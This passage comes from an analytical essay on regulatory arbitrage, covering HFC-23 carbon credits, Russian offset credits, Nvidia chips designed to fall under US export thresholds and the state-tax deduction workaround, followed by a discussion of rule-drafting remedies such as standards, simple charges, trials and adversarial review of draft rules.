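Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Companies in richer countries could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Some of the most profitable projects were at factories that make HCFC-22, a gas used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Making it also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which the treaty counted as 11,700 times as damaging as carbon dioxide. A factory that burned one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, usually at a cost of less than a dollar per credit.

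In this case somebody did the arithmetic in advance. In April 2005, Schneider, Graichen and Matz (2005), in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions*, estimated what the credits would be worth per kilogram of HCFC-22:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste gas per unit of HCFC-22 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Price of a credit | $5 | $10 | $15 |
| Profit from credits per kg of HCFC-22 | $0.30 | $1.80 | $5.00 |
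| Market price of HCFC-22 per kg | $2.40 | $1.70 | $1.10 |

In the middle case, the credits were worth more than the product. Schneider and colleagues warned that companies might increase production or build new factories just to earn credits.

The regulators had already seen some of the danger. By early 2005 they had limited the scheme to existing factories. They had also capped the waste a factory could claim for at 3% of its HCFC-22 output or its own lowest recent rate, whichever was lower, and used past production to limit how much HCFC-22 output counted.

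Five years later, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, examined 19 projects and more than 160 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, factories' waste rates varied a lot from year to year. Once factories could earn credits, most kept their rate at the cap or just above it, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

Two factories provided a natural experiment, because each had a period when it had used up its allowance and could earn nothing from waste. Both produced much less waste in those periods, and one got down to 1.1% of its HCFC-22 output. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year would earn about 2.2 million more credits, worth $22 million at $10 each, if its waste rose from 1.1% to 3%. Another factory made HCFC-22 at a steady rate until it reached its allowance, then cut back or shut down, and restarted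 on the first day of the next crediting year.

*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) argues that the caps also left some real reductions uncredited, and that these should be set against the apparently serious over-payment. A factory that would have released 120 tonnes of waste gas but could claim for only 100 still burned all 120, so the last 20 tonnes of reductions earned no credit. In the paper's middle scenario for 12 projects, factories received credits for about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would never have released. They burned about the same amount without credit, so on that estimate the gaming did almost no net harm.

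I think this is too generous. Munnings and colleagues had to assume what each factory would have released without the scheme, so they added growth to its 2002 emissions. If other factories could also have got down to about 1.1% when waste earned them nothing, most of the free gain disappears. Their other scenarios range from a moderate net harm to a very large net benefit. There is strong evidence that factories gamed the caps, but not of how much damage this did in total.

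The designers wrote the caps because they expected factories to inflate waste and production, but they assumed that past rates showed what factories would do without credits. They also based the caps partly on 2004 data, though the scheme was public by 2003, so a factory could raise its cap by producing more waste in the meantime. I class this as wrongly sized. Regulators later reduced the cap on the waste rate to 1%, and the EU barred its companies from using these credits after April 2013.

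The same thing then happened in Russia under Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme that let the host country approve its own projects. The earlier case had already shown how factories would respond. Three of four Russian factories had safeguards at first but dropped them, and the fourth never had any, according to Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. SEI's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds* reports that the operators removed the safeguards in 2011 and then raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels.

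At one factory making sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used in electrical equipment, waste rose from 2% of useful output before the factory could earn credits to 16.9% afterwards. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports an estimate by Lambert Schneider, who had helped to write the 2005 warning, that the Russian factories received 28 to 33 million credits too many, more than half of the 54 million they were given. Michael Wara, a law professor at Stanford, told the magazine that the result was "not at all surprising". I class the Russian case as predicted. The problem was that Russia approved the credits itself and had little reason to refuse, because its Kyoto target was so easy to meet that it could sell them and still comply.

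### Chips built to fit under a threshold

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second gave it a score of 4,992.

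Because a chip had to pass both thresholds, Nvidia needed to change only one of the two numbers. By November 2022 it was offering China the A800, with the processing power of an A100 but a slower link. The next year it did the same with its newer H100 and called the result the H800:

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
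| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free to export |

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The chips were adequate for training a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers organised the calculations to reduce delays from the slow links.

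The Commerce Department published no forecast of how chipmakers would redesign their products, and the rule took effect before the public could comment on it. But a threshold obviously encourages companies to make products that fall just below it, and officials chose to allow chips with slower links. They presumably thought that training a large model on such chips would be much harder than it was. If so, they expected the arbitrage but underestimated its effect.

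Any current language model would suggest slowing the link between chips if given the two thresholds and asked how to keep selling. It was harder to predict how much a slower link would delay training and how far good engineers could reduce that delay. Officials could have tested this in 2022 by limiting the links in a cluster of A100s to 400 GB/s and timing a training run. The test would still have understated how much engineers could reduce the delay after two years of practice.

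In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed threshold and added one for processing power per square millimetre of chip, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia responded with the H20. Chips above a certain density needed a licence if they scored 2,400 or more, and the H20 scored about 2,370. It is much weaker for training, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and that summer it agreed to grant them.

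### The games that tax scholars predicted

Most of these cases came to light after something had gone wrong. The 2017 US tax act is a fairer test of foresight because a group of tax scholars wrote down its weaknesses beforehand. In early December 2017, while the House and Senate were still working on a final bill, they published a paper describing ways to game it. *The Games They Will Play* warned that the official estimates might not fully include the cost of these games. The scholars updated their list for the final bill, which the president signed that month.

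Americans could previously deduct most of their state and local taxes from their federally taxed income. The act capped this deduction at $10,000 a year, which hit well-paid people in high-tax states such as New York. The scholars' best-known prediction was that those states would rearrange their taxes so that residents could keep deducting them.

States tried three main workarounds. New York, New Jersey and Connecticut let residents "donate" to state or local funds in return for a tax credit worth most of the gift, then deduct the gift as charity, which the cap didn't cover. The US Treasury stopped this in 2019 by requiring donors to subtract the credit from their deduction. New York also offered employers an optional payroll tax, which they could deduct in full, to replace part of their workers' income tax. Few employers signed up.

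The third workaround succeeded. Suppose a partner in a firm earns $1 million and owes $60,000 in state income tax. Under the cap, she can deduct only $10,000. If the state taxes the partnership instead, the firm deducts the full $60,000 before it passes on the profit, and the state gives the partner a credit so that she doesn't pay twice. At the top federal rate of 37%, deducting the extra $50,000 saves her $18,500 a year. The state loses almost nothing, and the federal government bears the cost.

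In 2018 Connecticut introduced a tax on pass-through businesses that let their owners avoid the federal cap on deducting state and local taxes. The IRS announced in 2020 that it would accept the deduction, and by 2025 about 36 states had followed Connecticut. Congress knew this was possible, because the official explanation of the final bill noted that businesses could still deduct taxes on the business itself, so I class the workaround as predicted. In 2025 Congress raised the cap to $40,000 for most households but left the workaround in place. Partners in a law firm can use it, but employees, including the firm's salaried lawyers, can't.

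The scholars' other predictions had mixed results:

| Predicted game | What followed |
|---|---|
| Employees become contractors to claim a new 20% deduction for business income | Treasury rules presume for three years that a worker who switches but does the same job is still an employee |
| Professional firms split off parts of the business that qualify for the deduction | Treasury rules blocked the main version |
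| Rich people shelter income in companies, which pay only 21% tax | Some large private-equity partnerships became companies, partly to attract more investors, but there was no obvious wider rush |

It would be a mistake to count the first two as false alarms, because the Treasury wrote rules against them.

The official estimates came from the Joint Committee on Taxation, which expected the cap, together with several other limits on personal deductions, to raise $668 billion over ten years and the 20% deduction to cost about $415 billion. The committee's estimates normally allow for some avoidance, but the published table gave only totals, so an outsider can't tell whether it had allowed for the partnership workaround. If the committee had published how much of the $668 billion it expected states to undo, later researchers could have checked that forecast. The scholars' list named the games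 but mostly left out how much money each would cost.

### What remembered failures can support

None of these cases is a clear example of a strategy that nobody had thought of. But five hand-picked cases can't establish that designers usually know the loopholes and only misjudge their size, and black liquor shows that complete surprises happen.

Researchers study rules like this because they failed on a large scale and somebody kept the data. They rarely devote a paper to a tax that raised roughly what officials expected. Johal and Sousa reviewed 59 British measures, including successes, and found most of them reasonably close to the original estimate. The failure rate among famous cases therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate among rules in general.

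Hindsight also makes warnings look more accurate than they were. Suppose that firms badly game 50 out of 1,000 new rules. Somebody had warned about 40 of those 50, but also about 380 of the 950 rules that turned out fine. A historian who studies only the failures finds a warning for 80% of them. An official who acted on every warning would have been right about 40 times in 420, or less than 10% of the time. A list made in advance, like the tax scholars', is therefore better evidence of foresight than a warning found afterwards, provided that someone also counts the predictions that failed.

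My classification also depends on hindsight. Once a strategy is famous, it is easy to find a guidebook or footnote that mentioned it and move the case from "missed" to "wrongly sized". If I counted a strategy as known only when the designers had written down an estimate of its use, most of these cases would be "missed".

The cases are better evidence about why firms responded as they did, because several include comparisons. Spanish banks could not save capital by setting up conduits, and they set up none. Two chemical factories made less waste when they earned nothing from it. The gap between fuel economy in the laboratory and on the road grew less in the United States, where carmakers were more likely to be penalized for misstating fuel economy. These comparisons are less vulnerable to the selection problem because they include places and periods in which gaming did not pay. They support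 the modest conclusion that firms respond strongly when a small change in form earns them a lot of money and nobody is likely to stop them.

A forecaster could have checked for those conditions in advance in every case here. But these cases can't show how many other rules met the same conditions and worked well anyway.

| Rule | Forecast beforehand | Response and size | Repair | Type of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
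| Capital for bank conduits | None known, but the 10% requirement implied low risk | Conduit debt reached $1.3 trillion; estimated bank losses of $68–204 billion | Partial in Basel II; US exemption ended in 2010 | Wrongly sized |
| Capital based on banks' own models | Impact studies on existing loans | German banks' estimates 0.5–1 points below actual default rates | Limit on the benefit, agreed in 2017 | Wrongly sized |
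| EU car emissions | None known for growth in gaming | Gap between road and laboratory rose from about 12% to almost 55% | New test in 2017; on-road monitoring from 2021 | Wrongly sized |
| Credits for HFC-23 in developing countries | Revenue scenarios in 2005 | Most factories kept waste at or just above the cap; net harm disputed | Cap cut to 1%; EU ban from 2013 | Wrongly sized |
| Credits for Russian factories | None needed, given the earlier scheme | 28–33 million excess credits | None of the excess credits withdrawn, as far as is known | Predicted |
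| Chip export controls | None published | A800 and H800, with orders worth billions of dollars | New thresholds in 2023, followed by the H20 | Wrongly sized |
| US cap on deducting state taxes | Scholars' list; official total with no figure for avoidance | Workaround in about 36 states | Donations blocked in 2019; partnership route still open | Predicted |

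## Writing rules that depend less on foresight

Firms gamed these rules because a small change in form paid well and nobody was likely to stop them. A drafter can change both conditions without knowing which trick a firm will use, but every way of doing so has drawbacks.

### Deciding afterwards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people may do, from standards, which leave a court to settle it afterwards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The city's 20-megawatt threshold is a rule. The ordinance could instead set a standard, requiring every data centre to pay "a fair share of the cost of the water system it relies on". A company couldn't avoid paying its share by dividing its site among three subsidiaries, even if the council had never thought of that tactic.

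In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write, because the lawmaker must study the matter beforehand, while a standard takes more work to use, because each party has to guess what a court will decide. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when many similar cases will arise, and standards when cases are rare or varied.

Suppose the rule costs the city $500,000 to prepare and each of ten companies $10,000 in legal advice, while the standard costs the city $50,000 and each company $60,000. The total is $600,000 for the rule and $650,000 for the standard. But under the rule, seven of the companies split their sites, and this costs the city $7 million a year. The standard is worth the extra $50,000 if it stops even one company from splitting its sites.

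A standard may not stop them all, because companies can game it too. A company can tell the court that its lenders insisted on three subsidiaries, and only the company knows whether that is true. Honest companies also lose certainty. One that always wanted a 19-megawatt site can't be sure a court won't treat it as a 54-megawatt site in disguise. Officials who decide case by case what is "fair" can also favour their friends.

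Tax law usually combines the two, backing exact provisions with a general doctrine. American courts can disregard a transaction that lacks "economic substance", meaning roughly that it changes nothing important except the tax bill. Congress put this doctrine into statute in 2010. Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, treats such doctrines as a way to lower the elasticity of taxable income. In the earlier example of a tax rise on 1,000 people with high incomes, a doctrine that named no specific schemes but cut the elasticity from 0.45 to 0.3 would bring in another £3.15 million.

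Weisbach adds that the doctrines can't identify avoidance perfectly, so taxpayers distort their behaviour in response to them too. A company might keep running a pointless side business to show that a deal had a commercial purpose.

A case about the computer maker Compaq shows that the result can depend heavily on how a court applies the test. In 1992 Compaq bought shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum that were about to pay a dividend, and sold them again almost at once. It received $22.55 million in dividends, paid $3.38 million of Dutch tax on them, and lost $20.65 million on the resale. It then claimed the Dutch tax as a credit against its American tax. In 1999 the US Tax Court counted the Dutch tax as a cost, which meant that Compaq had lost about $1.5 million before American tax and the deal made sense only as a way to save tax. In 2001 an appeals court didn't count it, which meant that Compaq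 had made about $1.9 million before American tax.

O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, objects to the pre-tax profit test itself, arguing that a deal profitable only after tax isn't necessarily a waste of resources. A wind farm that would lose money without its tax credit fails the test, yet Congress created the credit to get wind farms built. Adding diesel to black liquor also fails. To tell the two apart, a judge has to know what Congress wanted, which the profit figures don't show.

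Some judges are also reluctant to look past the wording. In 2017 an American appeals court allowed a family to move more than $5 million through an export company into two tax-free retirement accounts, where contributions were normally limited to a few thousand dollars a year. Each step complied with the tax code, and the court refused to let the tax authority relabel the payments.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule limits official discretion by requiring HMRC to consult an independent panel before using it. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, four years after the rule took effect. The effect of such a rule is hard to measure because it may deter schemes that no one ever hears about. Cowx and Kerr (2020) pointed out in *The general anti-avoidance rule* that hardly anyone had studied what these rules do, even as more countries adopted them. Any standard also depends on officials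 being willing to use it. The IRS accepted the paper companies' claims for black liquor, so a general power to refuse abusive claims would have made no difference unless the IRS had considered those claims abusive.

### Simple rules

The city could instead keep an exact rule and remove the reward for splitting. If it charged $20,000 a year for every megawatt, a 54-megawatt site would pay $1.08 million whether one company owned it or three did. In general, splitting an activity of size $a+b$ pays only if the charge $T$ satisfies

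$$T(a) + T(b) < T(a+b)$$

and under a charge proportional to size the two sides are always equal. The council doesn't have to foresee subsidiaries, or any other way of dividing a site. The price is that the city must now bill every small office with a server room, and companies can still move away or lie about their power use.

International bank regulation instead grew more detailed, from 30 pages in the first Basel agreement to 616 in the third. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that this detail did more harm than good. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving any equations. A large bank, by contrast, had to make several million calculations, many based on only 20 to 30 years of data, to work out its capital requirement. Estimates from so little data can reflect noise rather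 than a real pattern, and having so many of them gives banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage".

The simple alternative is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. A bank with $4 billion of capital, $60 billion of mortgages and $40 billion of government bonds has a leverage ratio of 4%. The risk-weighted ratio counts each asset according to its supposed risk. If mortgages count at half their value and government bonds at zero, the bank has only $30 billion of risk-weighted assets and a comfortable ratio of 13.3%.

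Haldane and Madouros compared how well leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios, measured before the 2007–08 crisis, predicted which of about 100 very large banks would fail. The 37 that failed had clearly lower leverage ratios than the survivors, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but their risk-weighted ratios were not detectably different.

In *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, a reply at the same conference, De Gregorio (2012) argued that leverage predicted failure well mainly because regulators had not limited it. Banks arrange their affairs to satisfy whichever ratio the regulator checks, so the ratio then reveals little about them, as Goodhart's law predicts. He thought that if regulators had limited leverage instead, it would have predicted poorly and the risk-weighted ratio would have done better.

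Some of the speech's own evidence supports him. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the result was reversed, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better. Haldane and Madouros suggested two possible reasons. American banks already faced a leverage limit and may have responded by buying riskier assets, or detailed measures may work better for simple banks. But when they fitted a model with five indicators to 1,000 of these banks, it predicted failures among other banks less well than a single measure of liquidity did. That makes the second reason less convincing, so gaming of the leverage limit is the more likely one.

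Later evidence shows the gaming more directly. In 2014 American regulators finalised a tighter leverage rule for the largest banks. Morgan, Choi and Holcomb found that the affected banks moved into riskier securities, which earned more and needed no more capital under the rule. Critics of this simple rule had predicted such gaming. The banks took the extra risk in their securities rather than their loans, where one might have expected it, according to Liberty Street Economics (2020), the New York Fed's research blog. A forecaster who had put only loans in the action set would have missed it. Yet the gaming seems to have done the banks no harm. They did not become riskier overall, apparently because the banks most constrained by the rule also raised a lot of capital.

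A regulator can make this kind of gaming harder by using both ratios. If the bank in the example swaps its $40 billion of government bonds for business loans that count in full, its leverage ratio stays at 4%, but its risk-weighted assets rise to $70 billion and its risk-weighted ratio falls to 5.7%, below the old minimum of 8%. Haldane and Madouros wanted to put the two ratios on a more equal footing. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested combinations of capital and liquidity measures on data from 2005 and 2006 to see which would have identified the global banks that later failed. They conclude that a small set of different measures works better than relying on one.

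De Gregorio's objection applies here too, since regulators then relied heavily on the risk-weighted ratio and banks had little reason to manipulate the others. Using two ratios also doesn't help with assets that a bank can remove from both, as American banks did with their conduits.

### Closing loopholes quickly

Rule-makers who can't foresee a loophole can still close it before it becomes worth using. A scheme that costs $K$ to set up and saves $s$ a year pays only if the loophole stays open for longer than $K/s$ years. If splitting a site costs $2.5 million and saves $1 million a year, a company needs two and a half years to recover the cost. A council known to close loopholes within a year would deter even companies that had thought of splitting.

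This works for schemes that take a long time to pay off, such as moving a factory. It fails for black liquor, because a mill's first claim covered the cost of its diesel. The payments ended after about a year, which is quick for tax law, but by then they had cost about $9 billion.

Officials can shorten the delay by making people report schemes. Since 2004, anyone who markets certain kinds of tax scheme in Britain has had to report them to HMRC, normally within five days of offering them. In 2025 HMRC proposed making failure to report a criminal offence. Reporting helps most with schemes that advisers sell to many clients. It helps less with schemes that a company devises for itself, and not at all with schemes whose inventors sincerely believe the reporting rules don't cover them.

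An expiry date limits the damage from a loophole even if nobody notices it. The American fuel credit kept expiring, so Congress needed a new cost estimate each time it considered an extension. Through this process, the official cost jumped in 2018, after refiners had begun claiming the credit for butane. A permanent credit would have given the estimators less reason to revisit the cost.

But expiry dates can end good rules too. To cut regulation, President Trump ordered several agencies in April 2025 to attach expiry dates to their energy regulations. Existing regulations would expire in about a year and new ones in at most five, unless the agency extended them. A firm facing an environmental limit that may lapse in a year doesn't need a loophole, because it can delay its investment and lobby against renewal. A scheduled review keeps the rule in force while officials check it, though they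 can put off a review more easily than they can ignore an expiry date.

The most drastic repair is to close a loophole retroactively, as if it had never been open. In October 1986 Congress gave estates a tax deduction for selling shares to a company's employee ownership plan, but did not require the deceased to have owned the shares. That December an executor, Jerry Carlton, bought shares in the telephone company MCI for $11.2 million and sold them to MCI's employee plan two days later for $10.6 million. The estate lost $631,000 on the shares but cut its tax by $2.5 million. Congress had expected the deduction to cost about $300 million over five years, but later estimates put the cost at up to $7 billion. At the end of 1987 Congress added the missing requirement and applied it from the date the deduction began.

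Only a backdated amendment could have stopped a scheme that paid off in two days. But Carlton had followed the law as it stood, and the estate lost both the deduction and the $631,000. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1994, partly because Congress had acted promptly. A government that did this often would discourage people from using deductions it wanted them to use. It can reduce the unfairness by announcing that it will close a loophole and backdating the law only to the day of the announcement, but it still loses the revenue from earlier transactions.

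### Trials and staged introduction

A trial shows what firms do under a real rule, including strategies that nobody listed, and what those strategies cost to use. In the levy example, it gives the drafters the number of firms that split their sites, the one thing they could not get from old records or a language model.

A trial can fail to reveal a loophole because firms know it is a trial. Suppose a company could save $1 million by gaming a one-year trial, and $1 million a year for the next ten years if the final rule has the same loophole. If its gaming alerts the council, it gains $1 million but loses the later $10 million. It therefore makes more money by behaving well during the trial if doing so raises the chance that the loophole survives by more than ten percentage points.

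A company might plausibly hide a trick during a trial if it is the only large company in the city. Hiding it makes less sense among 100 companies, because another will probably reveal it anyway. A trial should therefore be more informative about a crowded industry than about one with a few big firms, though it will still miss schemes that only become profitable after it ends. A company that wants the rule dropped has the opposite incentive, to make the trial look like a disaster.

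Officials can make it harder for companies to behave well only during checks by not announcing when the checks will happen. Haldane and Madouros recount that American regulators began asking banks for reports on surprise dates in 1869, because banks had been tidying up their accounts for dates they knew in advance. A city could measure power use on random nights. It could also leave the trial's end date open, but companies need to know the rules before they invest, so an open end date suits small changes better than large ones.

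Staged introduction has a different weakness in that firms respond before the first stage. Regulators finalised the leverage rule in 2014, but it took effect only in 2018. Morgan and colleagues found that banks began shifting to riskier securities almost exactly when the rule was finalised. An evaluator who compared 2017 with 2019 would have seen little change and concluded that banks had not responded. The comparison has to start before the announcement, or even earlier if firms saw the rule coming. It also has to run for long enough, since Johal and Sousa found that British anti-avoidance measures usually took longer to become fully effective than officials had assumed.

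### Asking someone to attack the draft

Before any of this, drafters can have people or AI models look for ways round the text, as Ascher proposed. A request for "loopholes" tends to produce a long list with no order of importance. It is more useful to ask for each strategy's steps, the words it relies on, who could use it, and the most it could cost. For the city's ordinance, which applies to sites that "draw" more than 20 megawatts, the start of such a list might be:

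| Strategy | Companies able to use it | Most it could cost a year | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the site among subsidiaries | 10 | $10 million | Legal fees; whether lenders object |
| Generate power on the site, so that it "draws" less from the grid | 4 | $4 million | Price of gas turbines |
| Shrink to 19 megawatts | 2 | $2 million | Lost business |

The third column is an upper limit, calculated by multiplying the number of companies by the charge. The rows overlap, so they don't add up to $16 million. An upper limit is much easier to produce than a forecast, and it is often enough to decide what to investigate. The upper limit for black liquor would have been billions of dollars a year.

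Somebody other than the searcher then has to check the list. A tax lawyer can judge whether a reading of the text would survive in court, but not whether a turbine would fit on the site. People in the industry know whether it would fit, but some will prefer to keep quiet. The city could offer a reward to anyone who reports a loophole that it then closes. A company that stands to save $1 million a year from a loophole won't report it for $50,000, but a student or a retired adviser might.

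Human checkers also disagree. Liu and colleagues report that two people agreed on 83% of pairs when judging whether plans from the SocioHack benchmark used the same weakness that a real amendment had closed. About 13% of the distinct plans that the trained model produced for the real rules matched no known amendment. Each of those could be a new loophole or a mistake, and a drafter would have to pay someone to find out which.

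A drafter can measure a reviewer's accuracy by planting flaws. If the city hides ten known loopholes in a practice draft and the reviewer reports six, the reviewer probably misses about four in ten of that kind. A second draft with no known flaws gives a rough count of false alarms. The drafter has to repeat the review after every round of patches, because a patch may close only one version of a loophole.

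### Whether to publish the list

A list of loopholes also shows people how to use them. If the drafters close a loophole before the rule takes effect, publishing it does little harm and lets outsiders check the fix. Publishing is a problem when loopholes stay open, either because closing them would cost too much or because the council needs persuading.

Let $q$ be the chance that companies find the loophole by themselves. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the council closes it in time if the list stays secret, and $p_1$ the chance if the list is public. Assume that companies will certainly use an open loophole once they have read about it. Publishing then lowers the expected loss if

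$$1 - p_1 < (1 - p_0)\,q$$

Suppose publicity raises the chance of a repair from 30% to 60%, and the loophole would cost $7 million. With publication, the expected loss is 40% of $7 million, or $2.8 million. With secrecy, it is $3.9 million if $q$, the chance that companies find the loophole themselves, is 80%, but only about $2 million if $q$ is 40%. In this example, the council should publish if $q$ is above roughly 57%.

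Cheap AI searches raise $q$, which strengthens the case for publishing. If any company can find a weakness by pasting the ordinance into a chatbot, hiding it mainly keeps it from residents, journalists and companies that never looked. Secrecy makes more sense for a loophole that depends on confidential facts, such as a gap in the inspectors' schedule.

Publishing an open loophole can also weaken the council's later legal case against a company that exploits it. The company could point to the list and argue that the council knew about subsidiaries and chose to allow them. Congress was open to the same argument over the partnership workaround, because its own official explanation had mentioned it. The council could counter this argument in advance by stating, next to each open loophole, that it considers the strategy abuse and will backdate any fix to the day of publication.
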